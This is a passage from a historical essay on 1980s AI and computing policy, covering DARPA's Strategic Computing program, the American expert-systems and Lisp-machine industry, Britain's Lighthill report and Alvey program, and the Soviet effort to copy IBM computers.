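As in Dewatripont and Maskin's model, continued funding depended on whether the next $5–6 million would buy enough, and by 1988 hardly anyone with influence thought it would. DARPA's managers also had less of the personal stake that Guriev describes. They usually stayed only a few years, and most of the program's founders had left by the end of 1985, so their successors could close projects without admitting a mistake of their own.

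### The pilot's and the navy's systems

The navy's project did much better, although it also had to show results. DARPA set up a test bed near the operational headquarters of the Pacific Fleet in Hawaii and fed it the same data the headquarters received. Officers tried each version and told the developers what to change. By 1987 the project's first expert system was doing in 90 minutes what had usually taken the staff 15 hours, and the navy was using it routinely. The land vehicle had no customer, which probably harmed it more than having to give demonstrations.

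The Pilot's Associate also had an interested customer, and its contractors, Lockheed and McDonnell, paid half the cost because they hoped to win a fighter contract. In March 1988, Lockheed's system dealt with a stuck fuel valve and revised a mission plan in a simulated flight. According to the Good Science Project, the system took 180 minutes to process 30 minutes of flight, but the planners were counting on faster computers.

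DARPA then told the air force to stop experimenting and prepare a product for an existing aircraft. A presidential commission had recently urged the agency to deliver usable equipment. The engineers switched to safer technology, and the final demonstration in 1992 was officially an "unqualified success". Carl Lizza, an air force scientist on the project, considered the result a failure, and no such system had entered service by the end of the decade.

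### What Jack Schwartz cut and spared

In November 1987 Jack Schwartz, a New York University mathematician who had helped develop a parallel computer, took over DARPA's computing office. Schwartz thought AI was possible in principle but far from ready, because computers were too slow and methods that worked on small problems failed on large ones. He also thought the field needed new ideas, which more money could not supply.

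Schwartz also disagreed with Strategic Computing's whole approach, which he compared to swimming toward a fixed destination against the current. DARPA's budget was small next to industry's, so he wanted the agency to act like a surfer and put its money into fields that were already moving. He considered parallel computing the most promising of these.

When Schwartz visited Carnegie Mellon, researchers presented three years of measured progress in speech recognition, autonomous driving and language processing. He replied that he saw no new ideas. He wanted evidence that the methods could eventually go much further, rather than just better performance.

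DARPA's total budget for AI and robotics, including both Strategic Computing and ordinary research, fell from $47 million in 1987 to less than $31 million in 1989. Spending on expert systems fell from $5.2 million in 1988 to $3 million in 1990. Schwartz increased funding for speech recognition, which was making progress toward standard tests, and for Navlab, partly because of Kanade's reputation. He also seems to have supported a battle-planning system that the army wanted.

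At the same time, Schwartz started new work on neural networks and machine learning, so he was abandoning AI based on hand-written rules more than the field as a whole. MITI made a similar move with Real World Computing a few years later.

The case against the cuts is that expert systems were already useful for planning. Robert Simpson, an AI manager at DARPA, listed more than 80 AI systems in use or at the prototype stage, and argued that the price of one bomber would fund the field for a decade. In 1990 the military used DART, a planning tool based on expert systems, to move an army corps from Europe to the Persian Gulf. Roland and Shiman repeat a claim that DART's contribution to the Gulf War justified everything Strategic Computing had spent on AI. Schwartz may have been right that these methods would not lead to general intelligence, but he may also have undervalued what they could do.

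The cuts did not last long. Simpson persuaded Craig Fields, a senior DARPA official who had earlier pressed for deeper cuts, to restore much of the basic AI budget for 1991. Barry Boehm, who replaced Schwartz in November 1989, also restored funding after leading AI researchers argued for it.

Parallel computing gained less under Schwartz than his enthusiasm for it suggests. He moved money from AI and the applications into parallel software, specialized chips and network access. But spending on new parallel machines stayed at around $20 million a year, and in 1989 the budget for giving researchers access to such machines was only $5 million, half the previous year's. DARPA needed another source of money to expand its work on parallel computing further.

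### High-performance computing

In October 1987 Squires proposed a five-year program to build computers that could perform a trillion operations per second. It kept the chips and parallel machines of Strategic Computing but dropped the AI. Squires was also helping to write a government-wide plan for high-performance computing. The White House science office published a strategy that November and a detailed plan in September 1989.

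DARPA had promised Congress intelligent machines for soldiers, sailors and pilots. The justification for the new plan was instead progress on "grand challenges", which included predicting the climate, designing drugs and understanding nuclear fusion. These problems required enormous calculations but no machine intelligence, so a faster computer could help with them directly.

Roland and Shiman accuse Squires of building a solution and then looking for problems to fit it. That seems too harsh a judgment on the new program. Unlike the land vehicle, it had customers in the many scientists who wanted faster computers. The United States had about 400 conventional supercomputers by March 1989, more than six times as many as in 1983.

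Strategic Computing meanwhile disappeared from public view. DARPA published its last annual report on the program in 1988. The next year, Squires drafted a plan for a second phase that moved machine intelligence from the top of the pyramid into the general category of software, but DARPA never released the plan. Fields, by then the agency's director, did not mention the program by name when he testified to Congress in March 1990.

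MITI could let the Fifth Generation project expire, but Strategic Computing had no obvious end point. If DARPA had closed it openly, it would have had to explain to Congress why so much money had not produced machine intelligence. DARPA instead moved the strongest parts into a popular new program, which spared it that explanation.

Congress first gave DARPA money for high-performance computing in the fall of 1990, and President Bush signed the High Performance Computing Act in December 1991. For fiscal 1992, the White House requested $638 million for high-performance computing across the government, $149 million more than the year before. DARPA's share of the increase was $49 million, more than its entire 1987 budget for AI and robotics.

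In May 1993 congressional auditors reported that DARPA had put too much emphasis on hardware when software was still too primitive to make parallel machines useful. They also found that it had favored two suppliers, Intel and Thinking Machines. Squires lost his job that August, and Thinking Machines filed for bankruptcy a year later. About 90% of its computers had gone to federal agencies and defense contractors, according to "Computer technology," John Alic's 2003 review of the history in *Issues in Science and Technology*. Some people thought DARPA's support had shielded the company from the market for too long.

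### Was it a collapse?

Budget figures suggest that annual spending on Strategic Computing stayed close to its 1987 level, rather than collapsing, long after officials had stopped talking about the program. DARPA's accounts show total spending of $1,000.4 million by the time the program formally ended on 30 June 1993. Allocations for 1985 through 1988 add up to $418.5 million, which leaves about $582 million for 1984 and the five years from 1989 to 1993, or an average of $97 million a year. This calculation is rough because it mixes allocations with later accounts.

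"Collapse" better describes what happened to the original goal and to some of the people pursuing it. Funding for AI and robotics fell by about a third in two years, and funding for expert systems fell by over 40%. Cuts of that size would have hurt a laboratory that depended on one of those budgets, regardless of DARPA's total spending.

Strategic Computing is therefore a case of redirection. DARPA kept funding advanced computing but abandoned individual projects fairly quickly, sometimes while they were improving. Whether "the state" persisted depends on whether one looks at the agency, the program or the land vehicle.

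### What survived

Navlab outlasted Strategic Computing, which had funded it. Carnegie Mellon's researchers built a second version on an army vehicle. They used neural networks, which the program's planners had discounted, to drive it at up to 62 miles per hour. The university had five Navlabs by 1995. DARPA returned to autonomous ground vehicles in the early 1990s, this time sharing the cost with the army.

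*DARPA's Impact on AI* (Brachman, Gunning and Burke, 2020) traces this work to the robot races that DARPA organized in the 2000s. It includes a recollection by Sebastian Thrun, who led Google's self-driving car project and recruited most of its early team from those races. One recruit was Chris Urmson, who had directed a winning Carnegie Mellon team. The earlier work is connected to Google's project through Carnegie Mellon and its people, since little of the 1980s software could have been useful by then.

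The program also left behind trained researchers and better software. By late 1988, DARPA estimated that the program had helped produce 100 doctorates and 120 master's degrees in computer science. By the fall of 1989, a Carnegie Mellon speech system could recognize a 1,000-word vocabulary with 94% accuracy without first adapting to the speaker. At least 150 sites were using Mach, an operating system for parallel and networked computers, by 1990.

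Roland and Shiman conclude that the program failed because its parts never connected. DARPA got faster machines and some useful AI, but it could not combine them into the intelligent systems it had promised. Roland and Shiman doubt that any plan could have coordinated technologies that researchers had not yet invented. They also think DARPA probably spent the money as effectively as any government research program, and more effectively than most.

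Many of the program's veterans believed that it had made a historic contribution to computing. Brachman and his coauthors, who tell the story from DARPA's side, are more modest. They accept that the land vehicle and the Pilot's Associate did not succeed, but argue that these projects set the stage for decades of more specialized research. Navlab is the best evidence for this claim, which is hard to test because almost any early project can be said to have prepared the way for later ones.

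Alic thought it misleading to call the program a failure, since it had many aims and military technology can take 15 or 20 years to reach the field. He acknowledged that the program had produced few civilian products so far. He also criticized the historians for not comparing its budget with what DARPA and other agencies were already spending on similar work. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell how much of the progress in parallel computing or speech recognition would have happened if the program had not existed.

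Congress did not ask DARPA to account for Strategic Computing when the program's money moved to high-performance computing. It might have done so if DARPA had closed the program openly. Roland and Shiman recommend that Congress require a review after any program of this size.

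## The American expert-systems industry, 1980–1993

The university laboratories that DARPA supported also supplied founders and technology for a private industry. From about 1980, researchers from MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon started companies to sell expert systems and the special computers programmers used to develop them. *If It Works, It's Not AI* (Phillips, 1999) traced thirteen such companies through press reports and more than twenty interviews. Most grew quickly until about 1986, but few were still selling the same products in 1993.

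### Rules and the machines that ran them

An expert system kept its store of facts and rules separate from its inference engine, the program that applied them to a particular case. Here are two invented rules for checking a computer order:

```
IF the order includes a disk drive but no disk controller
THEN add a disk controller.

IF the order has more controllers than the cabinet has slots
THEN add a second cabinet.
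```

If a customer orders a disk drive but forgets the controller, and other controllers already fill the cabinet, the engine uses the first rule to add a controller. The order then meets the second rule's condition, so the engine adds a cabinet. As in Prolog, the programmer does not specify the sequence. A rule's conclusion could also be uncertain. MYCIN, a Stanford program that helped doctors choose antibiotics, could count a patient's serious burns as "suggestive evidence" of a particular bacterium.

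Customers could buy a finished application or a shell, an inference engine for which they had to supply the rules. The four best-known software companies, Teknowledge, IntelliCorp, Inference and Carnegie Group, mainly sold shells.

Programmers wrote most of the early shells in Lisp, the favorite language of AI researchers. Lisp programs build lists that grow and shrink as they run, so they need a lot of memory and the computer must keep clearing out old data. The PDP-10, a shared computer, could address only 262,144 memory locations. A Lisp machine was a workstation for one person, with a larger memory space and a processor designed for the language. It attached a few bits to each piece of data to record its type, so the hardware could catch some errors while a program ran. Graylin, Kjolaas and colleagues, in *Symbolics, Inc*, cite a small test program that took up 576 bits on a PDP-10 but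 only 160 on an early Lisp machine.

### Why companies paid

The best-known success was XCON, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon developed for the computer maker Digital Equipment. Digital sold its VAX computers in many combinations of parts. From 1980 XCON checked that orders were complete and worked out how the parts fitted together. By the mid-1980s Digital credited it with saving tens of millions of dollars a year.

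XCON was also expensive to maintain, because any new product could make old rules wrong. If Digital had introduced a disk drive with a built-in controller, the first rule above would have added a part that nobody needed. Someone would then have had to find that rule and any others that depended on it. Digital kept a permanent staff for this work, but few of the companies that hoped to copy XCON had one.

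American Express also benefited from an expert system. In 1986 it hired Inference to develop Authorizer's Assistant, which helped staff decide whether to approve credit-card purchases. The first prototype had 520 rules and took six months to build. According to Phillips, the productivity savings alone gave the company an annual return of 45–67% on its investment.

Many other customers were buying to find out what the technology could do. In a 1986 survey, most executives in financial services were unenthusiastic about expert systems, but a significant share thought they could not risk staying out. Some large companies also bought stakes in their suppliers. Digital paid $2 million for 10% of Carnegie Group, and General Motors paid $3 million for 11% of Teknowledge. Ford put about $14 million into Inference, partly through contracts to build systems for Ford. Some of the industry's sales were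 therefore to its shareholders, who might have bought less from suppliers in which they had no stake.

Market forecasts were much too high. Expert-system sales reached $74 million in 1985, and in 1986 analysts expected them to reach $800 million by 1990. Forecasts of 1990 revenue for the whole AI market ranged from $2 billion to $12 billion, but Phillips puts the actual figure at around $400 million. She also warns that reputable magazines published very different numbers for the same year.

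### Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc.

Two rival companies came out of MIT's AI laboratory in 1980. Richard Greenblatt, one of the inventors of the Lisp machine, wanted Lisp Machines Inc. (LMI) to fund its growth from its own profits. Most of his colleagues joined Symbolics, which sought outside investors. Weinreb, in *Rebuttal to Stallman's Story About The Formation of Symbolics and LMI*, calls Greenblatt's plan totally unrealistic for a hardware manufacturer. LMI had sold only 23 machines by the end of 1983, and it eventually took venture capital as well.

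Investors were willing to refinance a company that was doing badly. By late 1985 LMI had not made a profit since 1980 and was losing market share to Symbolics. Its new chief executive still raised another $18.1 million that year, bringing total investment to $40 million. LMI had about 170 employees and had sold $10 million of products in 1984. It filed for bankruptcy on 1 April 1987, less than two years after the new chief executive arrived.

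Symbolics was much larger. It went public in November 1984 and had more than half of the $200 million market for Lisp machines in 1986. Graylin and colleagues give its revenue for the three fiscal years after the peak of the boom. The totals here are sums of their figures.

| Fiscal year | Products ($ million) | Services ($ million) | Total ($ million) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1986 | 101.6 | 12.6 | 114.2 |
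| 1987 | 82.1 | 21.6 | 103.7 |
| 1988 | 55.6 | 25.5 | 81.1 |

The downturn came in the second half of 1986. *Re: Symbolics stock* (Horton, 1988) reproduces a May 1988 trade article reporting that Symbolics had lost money for six straight quarters and that business had been brisk until a year and a half earlier. The company lost more than $25 million in fiscal 1987. In December 1986 its board hired Brian Sear to cut costs. Sear wanted to sell the company's software separately from its machines, while Russell Noftsker, the chief executive, wanted to keep designing advanced hardware. The board forced both men out in January 1988.

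Symbolics had once employed more than 1,000 people, but its next chief executive cut the staff to 450. The company became profitable again for a while in 1989. It then sold off parts of the business and filed for bankruptcy on 28 January 1993, more than six years after its losses began.

Larger companies also sold Lisp machines and could have covered the losses with income from their other businesses. Texas Instruments did this for several years. Tech Monitor reported that the company's AI and industrial automation work lost money in 1987, partly because a major customer, presumably LMI, had gone bankrupt. Texas Instruments still introduced a cheaper Lisp machine in March 1988 and kept selling the line until early 1991. Xerox, by contrast, moved its AI business into a new company in 1988 and closed it the next year. Having plenty of cash, a major factor in Dewatripont and Maskin's model,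 allowed companies to persist but did not guarantee that they would.

### Teknowledge and IntelliCorp

Teknowledge began in 1981 as a consulting business run largely by Stanford researchers. In 1984 it introduced M.1, a shell for personal computers that cost $12,000, a fifth of the price of IntelliCorp's KEE. Its salespeople demonstrated M.1 with a program that chose wines for a meal, which did not impress corporate buyers. The company also sold a more powerful shell, but the two were incompatible, so customers who outgrew M.1 had to rewrite their rules.

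Teknowledge went public in March 1986 at $13 a share, 81 times its annualized earnings. Yet software had accounted for only a quarter of its sales in the second half of 1985, and services for half. A rival was soon selling an expert-system shell for $99. In 1988 Teknowledge lost $10 million on revenue of $14 million. Around the end of that year it merged with American Cimflex, a supplier of factory computer systems that also had financial problems.

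IntelliCorp lasted longer. In Computer History Museum's *AI* (2018), a transcript of a meeting of expert-systems pioneers, co-founder Peter Friedland puts the company's revenue at about $2 million in 1984, $9 million in 1985 and $20 million at the peak a couple of years later. He agrees that it was worth around $80 million in 1986. Its last profitable year of the period was 1989, when it made almost $1 million on revenue of $22 million.

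IntelliCorp then began replacing KEE with a different kind of programming tool. The change confused its customers, who stopped buying. In August 1991 IntelliCorp agreed to sell itself to KnowledgeWare for $34 million, less than half of its value five years earlier, but the deal collapsed that November. Friedland, who had left in 1987, remembered the downturn as starting in about 1992, but the company's results show that it started in about 1990.

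### Why customers stopped buying

Cheaper workstations did the most damage to the hardware companies. In 1988 a Symbolics machine cost between $36,000 and $125,000, while a Sun workstation that ran Lisp well enough for many developers cost $14,000. Tom Knight, another of the Lisp machine's inventors, thought Symbolics's machines made programmers much more productive. But a Sun could also do other work, and it improved along with the rest of the computer industry. General-purpose workstations like Sun's also competed with Japan's inference machines.

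Symbolics had also nearly run out of buyers. There were about 7,000 Lisp machines in the world by 1988, and one industry analyst suggested that they might outnumber experienced Lisp programmers. The company's income from services doubled over the same two years that its product sales fell by 45%, which suggests that many customers were still using their machines but did not need more.

Cheap workstations expanded the software companies' potential market, because more people could now afford to run a shell. IntelliCorp adapted KEE to Sun machines and then to personal computers, and its revenue held up until the end of the decade. But customers found the software very hard to use. An expert system was most useful when it could read a company's existing databases, but few corporate programmers knew Lisp well enough to connect the two. Douglas Lenat, who advised Inference, recalled that customers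 began by switching off most of the advanced features of the company's shell because they did not understand them. Phillips concludes that companies put very few of the decade's expert systems into regular use.

The systems that did go into use needed constant updating. At another session of the same meeting, which the Computer History Museum also recorded, the industry analyst Paul Harmon estimated that a knowledge base would be out of date within a year or two. Digital processed so many orders that maintaining XCON was worth the expense, but maintaining a system that advised a few engineers on an occasional problem probably was not.

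These difficulties help to explain why so many customers never placed a second order. Brad Allen of Inference remembered sales of a million dollars a month almost as soon as the product shipped, but called the demand "an illusion because it was all early adopters". After trying the technology, those customers decided that it was too expensive or that they could do the work themselves. Allen was recalling this thirty years later, but his account fits the pattern of sales.

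Other veterans blamed academic founders and weak managers. Harmon disagreed, because companies run by other kinds of people were selling shells for mainframes and personal computers, and their market faded at about the same time. His point also counts against blaming Lisp alone.

Investors continued to back some AI companies during the so-called "AI winter." LMI went bankrupt in 1987, but in June 1990 AICorp, whose expert-system shell worked with ordinary IBM mainframes and their databases, raised $21.4 million in a public offering that valued it at $80 million.

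### How much of it was government money?

The government's exact share of these companies' sales is hard to establish, because much of its money reached them indirectly. The share matters because if the government had been the main customer, the companies' fall would mostly show what happened when it stopped buying. Graylin and colleagues found that many Symbolics machines went to missile-defense researchers whose sponsors did not demand cost-effective results, but they give no percentage. One of the few clear figures is for Carnegie Group, which got 40% of its revenue from defense work when it lost that business in 1992 and laid off a fifth of its staff.

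Phillips thinks that DARPA's research money accounted for a large part of the AI market and left many companies unable to adapt to corporate customers. Her main counterexample is Inference, which had weaker ties to the leading laboratories and found DARPA contracts harder to get, so it had to look for private customers early. She thinks this helped it survive. Allen, however, said that federal money had distorted even Inference's idea of its market.

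DARPA's budget limited how much of the industry it could have funded directly. The agency spent $47 million on all AI and robotics in 1987, less than half of Symbolics' revenue alone that fiscal year. Phillips also repeats a claim that Strategic Computing gave aerospace companies $700 million to become expert in AI, which is hard to believe because it would have been most of the program's budget. Other defense agencies and their contractors also bought AI products, so the government's total share could still have been large.

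The timing and size of DARPA's cuts also make them an unlikely cause of the hardware collapse. Symbolics was losing money by late 1986 and LMI failed in April 1987, but Jack Schwartz did not take over DARPA's computing office until that November. Symbolics's annual product sales fell by $46 million between fiscal 1986 and 1988, while DARPA's annual spending on AI and robotics fell by just over $16 million between 1987 and 1989. Graylin and colleagues link part of Symbolics's decline to the end of the missile-defense program, but that program continued until 1993.

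The software companies are a less clear case. Teknowledge's worst year, 1988, coincided with Schwartz's cuts, and Inference's co-founder Chuck Williams told Phillips that waning government interest had already put many AI companies in trouble in early 1987. But IntelliCorp made a profit in 1989, when DARPA's AI budget was low, and declined after DARPA had begun to restore that budget.

The private retreat from Lisp machines therefore looks largely independent of DARPA's decisions, while the retreat from software was probably only partly independent of them. The boom was much less independent, because government money had helped create the early demand that investors mistook for a mass market.

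### What survived

By 1999 only two of Phillips's thirteen companies, LMI and the software firm Palladian, had disappeared altogether. That count probably overstates the industry's survival rate, since she chose well-known firms from a field of dozens. Most of the others had changed their business. Inference sold software for call centers, and Carnegie Group had become part of a British company. AICorp merged with a competitor and then joined a larger firm, which sold its technology as a tool for writing business rules. Symbolics went bankrupt, but another company bought its assets and continued to support its software.

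Employees took their skills elsewhere. Just before LMI failed, the team that built its expert system for controlling industrial processes left to form Gensym. By 1999 Gensym had more than 250 employees and annual revenue of $35 million, over three times LMI's sales in 1984. Former Stanford students founded Trilogy, which sold software that was in effect a general version of XCON to companies with complicated products. The founders wrote it in C++, an ordinary commercial language, and supplied much of the knowledge themselves.

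Some customers continued their AI work without the specialist suppliers. *Early AI Applications at Schlumberger*, by Smith, Schoen and Tenenbaum, describes twenty years of such work at the oilfield-services company. NASA engineers wrote CLIPS, their own version of Inference's shell, because they needed one that ran without a Lisp machine. They licensed it at a low price, and it became widely used.

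Most of what these companies knew, then, probably survived when the market forced them to close. Some of the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The National Research Council traces features of Java and later databases to Lisp and other AI research, but much of that research came from universities and would have survived without Symbolics.

These companies lost mainly knowledge of particular jobs. Syntelligence had spent years recording how specialists judged financial risks. Its co-founder Peter Hart said that after the company's sale this experience disappeared inside the buyer and never reached universities, so others later had to work it out again. If Harmon was right about knowledge bases, much of the detail would soon have been out of date, but the lessons about how to collect it would have lasted longer. MITI gave away the Fifth Generation software when its project ended, but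 nobody had a similar reason to publish what Syntelligence had learned.

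## Two opposite state responses: Britain and the Soviet Union

By the early 1970s the British and Soviet governments both had reason to be disappointed with their countries' computing, and they reacted in opposite ways. Britain's main funder of university science lost confidence in AI for most of a decade after one critical report. The Soviet government decided in the late 1960s that its computers were too far behind, so it funded a large program to copy American ones and kept funding it even though the copies arrived years late.

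### Why Britain commissioned the Lighthill report

The Science Research Council paid for most British AI research, which was concentrated at Edinburgh and Sussex. Applications for AI grants were increasing, and the Edinburgh researchers wanted an expensive American computer, the PDP-10. They were also quarreling about what AI was for. Howe, who was at Edinburgh at the time and later ran the department, writes in *Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh University* (2007) that the council heard about the quarrels and responded by ordering a review. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) suggests that the council was also worried about costs.

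The council's chairman, Brian Flowers, chose James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician known for his work on fluids, because he came from outside the field. *What is science for?* (Agar, 2020) reports that, according to Lighthill's papers, the council gave him a preliminary steer, and he worked on the review for 39 days and charged £491.40. He finished in July 1972, and the council published his survey early in 1973 with replies from four academics. Chilton Computing's *Lighthill Report* reproduces all five texts.

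Lighthill divided AI into three categories:

- A, advanced automation, aimed to replace people in particular tasks, such as reading print or assembling products.
- B, building robots, covered machines and programs that imitated human abilities without doing useful work. It included programs that played chess or stacked imaginary blocks.
- C, computer-based studies of the central nervous system, used computer models to test theories in psychology and neurobiology.

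Lighthill thought categories A and C had made respectable progress, though less than researchers had hoped, and that each would do best in close contact with engineers or biologists. Category B was supposed to connect them and make AI a single field, but he judged that it was failing and predicted that AI would split in two.

Lighthill's main technical criticism concerned the "combinatorial explosion". A program with ten options at every step must consider 1,000 sequences to look three steps ahead, and 10 billion to look ten steps ahead. A computer ten times as fast can look only one step further. Programmers limited the search with heuristics, rules of thumb taken from human experience. The best chess programs relied on a human-designed formula for scoring positions, and they still played only as well as a good club player. Lighthill concluded that programs succeeded only when their authors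 supplied detailed knowledge of a narrow subject. One program he praised worked out the structure of chemicals from laboratory data. The expert-systems companies of the 1980s built their business on this kind of narrow knowledge.

Lighthill wrote that people who studied the field generally thought it unrealistic to expect general-purpose learning systems with a large store of knowledge in the twentieth century, and they were right. But he also refused to consider anything that might happen after 2000, because he thought it too uncertain to affect current decisions. He therefore could give no credit to basic research that needed more than about 25 years to produce results.

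### The replies

Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, argued that B should stand for "basic". In his view, its aim was to find the general principles of intelligent behavior, whether or not they were useful or matched how the brain works. Researchers in B had also developed programming languages and ideas that the other two categories depended on. AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion for years, and part of their research was learning how to use heuristics to deal with it.

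Sutherland was much less complimentary about British work. He thought much of it was about seven years behind the leading American laboratories, and Britain had too few first-class researchers to justify spending, say, £1 million immediately. He proposed sending young scientists to the United States, buying a PDP-10, and giving generous support for five to seven years to anyone good enough to use it.

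Donald Michie, who had founded the Edinburgh group, rejected this view of British research. He complained that Lighthill had read the leading Americans but had not asked for their opinions. He wrote that robots were used to test theories of intelligence, much as wind tunnels are used to test theories of flight. He also pointed out that a panel of computer professionals, who knew more about computing than Lighthill did, had recently advised the council to give the field special encouragement.

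Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, mostly agreed with Lighthill. He thought "artificial intelligence" covered activities too varied for any single policy to be sensible, and that cutting it off would be as disastrous as giving it privileged access to money. Christopher Longuet-Higgins of Edinburgh also accepted much of the criticism, but saw scientific value in writing theories of human thought as computer programs.

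The American AI pioneer John McCarthy debated Lighthill on television. In *Lessons from the Lighthill Flap*, McCarthy (1990) recalled pointing out that scientists had studied turbulence for a century without fully understanding it. Lighthill, an expert on fluids, replied that it was time to give up on turbulence too. Lighthill's colleagues kept studying it and, McCarthy wrote, made considerable advances. If McCarthy remembered the exchange correctly, Lighthill's standard would also have ended much worthwhile research outside AI.

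### How much Britain cut

Lighthill made no costed recommendations, and the published survey left out his comments on particular British projects. The council made the funding decisions. Chilton Computing describes a "massive loss of confidence" in AI among British academics and the council, lasting almost a decade, but neither it nor Howe gives figures for AI grants before and after the report.

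Staff numbers at Edinburgh give some idea of the damage. In 1974 the university merged most of its AI groups into one department and moved Michie into a separate unit, while Longuet-Higgins left for Sussex. By 1979 the department had only four academic staff, according to Williams (2024). That figure exaggerates the loss, because it leaves out Michie's unit and because two prominent researchers moved to Edinburgh's computer science department that year. Another founder, Richard Gregory, had left for Bristol in 1970, before the report.

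The remaining researchers still did important work. David Warren developed Edinburgh Prolog, which strongly influenced Japan's Fifth Generation project. McCarthy doubted that the report had done much harm "except to the British competitive position". Lighthill went further in a 1982 letter that Agar quotes, claiming that his report had helped AI at Edinburgh flourish by sidelining Michie. He was defending his own record, but Howe's account partly supports him, since the quarrels were real and an earlier reorganization had failed to end them.

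### Alvey brings the money back

In October 1982 Needham, who had sided with Lighthill ten years earlier, co-wrote a report to the research council that recommended a "significant upgrading" of Edinburgh's staff and facilities. By then expert systems had made AI look useful, and Japan's plans had alarmed British companies. A minister told Parliament that the government had set up a committee under John Alvey, British Telecom's head of research, at the industry's request (Hansard, 1983).

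The Alvey program began in June 1983 with £350 million for five years of research on advanced computing, including AI. According to Elektor's *Computers of tomorrow* (1986), the government's share was £200 million and industry's was £150 million, or 43%. British companies therefore had to decide whether the work was worth some of their own money, unlike the Japanese companies in the Fifth Generation project. Most projects brought companies and universities together. Edinburgh's AI department grew from 4 academic staff to 15.

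The Scientist's *Alvey provides model for collaboration* praised the program for getting rival companies to work together and attracting leading scientists back to Britain, but McCarthy thought officials had pursued a competitive advantage while ignoring the science it would depend on.

A government committee asked for $1.5 billion to extend Alvey, more than twice the program's original budget, with $800 million for research and $700 million for applications, according to Stansell, in *U.K. Panel Seeks $1.5 Billion to Extend Alvey Computer Project*. The government refused. In April 1988 a minister confirmed in Hansard (1988) that Alvey would have no follow-up. Britain would instead take part in ESPRIT II, a European research program, and spend about £84 million over five years on a program of its own, or about £17 million a year. Under Alvey, the government had spent an average of £40 million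 a year. An MP complained that this left a void in support for applying new techniques, for which the committee had wanted nearly half of its money.

Politics probably influenced the decision more than disappointing results did. The official evaluation, Guy and others' *Evaluation of the Alvey programme for advanced information technology*, did not appear until 1991, three years after the decision. Keliher (1987), in *Policy-making in information technology*, asked why a government that advocated withdrawing from the market had funded one of Britain's fastest-growing industries. Sharing research costs with the rest of Europe and leaving applications to companies gave such a government an obvious way to withdraw when the five years ended. Alvey therefore ended on schedule, like the Fifth Generation project, and part of its budget went to a new purpose.

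### The Soviet decision to copy IBM

In 1964 IBM announced System/360, a family of computers of different sizes that could all run the same programs. A customer who outgrew a small model could buy a larger one without rewriting software. The Soviet Union had no comparable family. According to the Russian Virtual Computer Museum, only one Soviet series included machines of different power with even a roughly similar design, just as factories and whole industries were starting to need common standards.

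Soviet leaders acknowledged in 1967 that earlier efforts to speed up computer development had failed and that the gap with the West was growing. They approved a single family of machines, the Unified System, also known as Ryad ("row" or "series"), to replace the country's incompatible designs. Accounts disagree about when they decided to copy IBM. Holland (1974) wrote in *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Vol. 4, No. 3* of hearing about the plan from a senior Soviet scientist in about 1964, but the official history put the decision in December 1969. By then the Unified System was a joint project with Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, East Germany, Hungary and Poland.

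The first three Soviet models were supposed to perform 20,000, 100,000 and 500,000 operations per second. Levin recounts in *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part II)* that factories in Minsk, Yerevan and Moscow made them. Copying a successful design was meant to save time and money, mainly because the machines could run software IBM had already written.

The Soviet leadership had thus responded to a technical disappointment by abandoning much of its own engineers' work, a far larger redirection than DARPA's. After that, the government persisted. An early American intelligence report, *Soviet RYAD Computer Program*, described the project as "in serious trouble" and at least three years late, but the Soviet Union and its allies went on to a second generation of machines in the late 1970s and had begun a third by 1984.

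### Did the gap close?

The first two generations each reached users seven to eight years after the IBM machines they copied, according to the CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985). The program therefore roughly kept pace with IBM but did not catch up. When the CIA also counted the quality and number of machines, it put Soviet users about four years further behind. It estimated the American lead in other technologies by comparing the dates when similar civilian products first appeared.

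| Technology | American lead in late 1984 (years) |
|---|---:|
| Semiconductor memory | 3–5 |
| Microprocessors | 4–6 |
| 16-bit minicomputers | 4–6 |
| Mainframes (Unified System) | 7–8 |
| Supercomputers | at least 9 |
| High-performance magnetic disks | about 10 |

The CIA expected most of these gaps to widen during the rest of the 1980s. Its analysts relied heavily on catalogs, brochures and informants, so the exact numbers are somewhat uncertain. But the Soviet figures they used for computing speed tended to overstate the machines' performance.

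The reward system helps explain why users received poor service. Ministries and their factories had to meet production quotas, and the CIA found that they often did so at the expense of quality. Suppose a factory with a quota of 100 computers finds faults in 30 of them. Holding those 30 back for repair would make it miss the quota, so it has a reason to ship them and leave customers to deal with the faults. Installation and maintenance were also poor, since a machine counted as output whether or not anyone could use it. Managers also had little reason to risk missing a quota by trying something new.

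### START

In 1985 the Soviet government responded to Japan's Fifth Generation by backing START, a smaller and quite different program. START was a temporary team drawn from several academic groups and industrial companies to work on a new generation of computers. Krayneva (2023) describes it as a new way of organizing research during perestroika, Mikhail Gorbachev's economic reforms. The team built prototype computers and "intelligent" programs in about three years.

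Industry did not use START's best results. *The START Project*, an account by one of its leaders, attributes this to the country's economic and political crisis. That is plausible, though Japan's computer makers also ignored the Fifth Generation machines without facing such a crisis. The START team's work contributed to the founding of a computing institute in Siberia in 1990. The Soviet state set a time limit on START even while it paid for the Unified System year after year.

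### Why the Soviet Union stayed behind

The government's continued funding of poor results doesn't fully explain the Soviet lag, because several other causes would have held the program back however the government had funded it.

Western export controls limited what Soviet factories could buy. The CIA expected that complete production lines from the West or Japan would narrow particular gaps, at least for a while, so the controls probably made a difference. But they were far from complete, since Soviet engineers had copies of most of the IBM system software released before 1978, and the government could sometimes buy a whole factory.

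One such purchase shows that foreign equipment was not enough by itself. In December 1976 a Japanese company handed over a plant in Yerevan for making plated-wire memory, an expensive type that could survive radiation. The plant could produce 120 million bits a year, but in its first 18 months it made fewer than 8 million, less than 5% of its capacity for that period. The CIA attributed the shortfall to poor Soviet metals rather than to the Japanese machinery. Export controls cannot explain the plant's failure, though this was a single case and the Japanese supplier had just abandoned the product.

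Weak manufacturing affected chips too. Soviet engineers often spread a processor over several chips because their factories struggled to make a complete one on a single chip. Low production then made it harder to find the causes of defects, which American companies did partly by making enormous numbers of chips. Companies outside the communist countries shipped over 60 million microprocessors in 1983, and the CIA suspected that Soviet output was between a hundredth and a thousandth of that.

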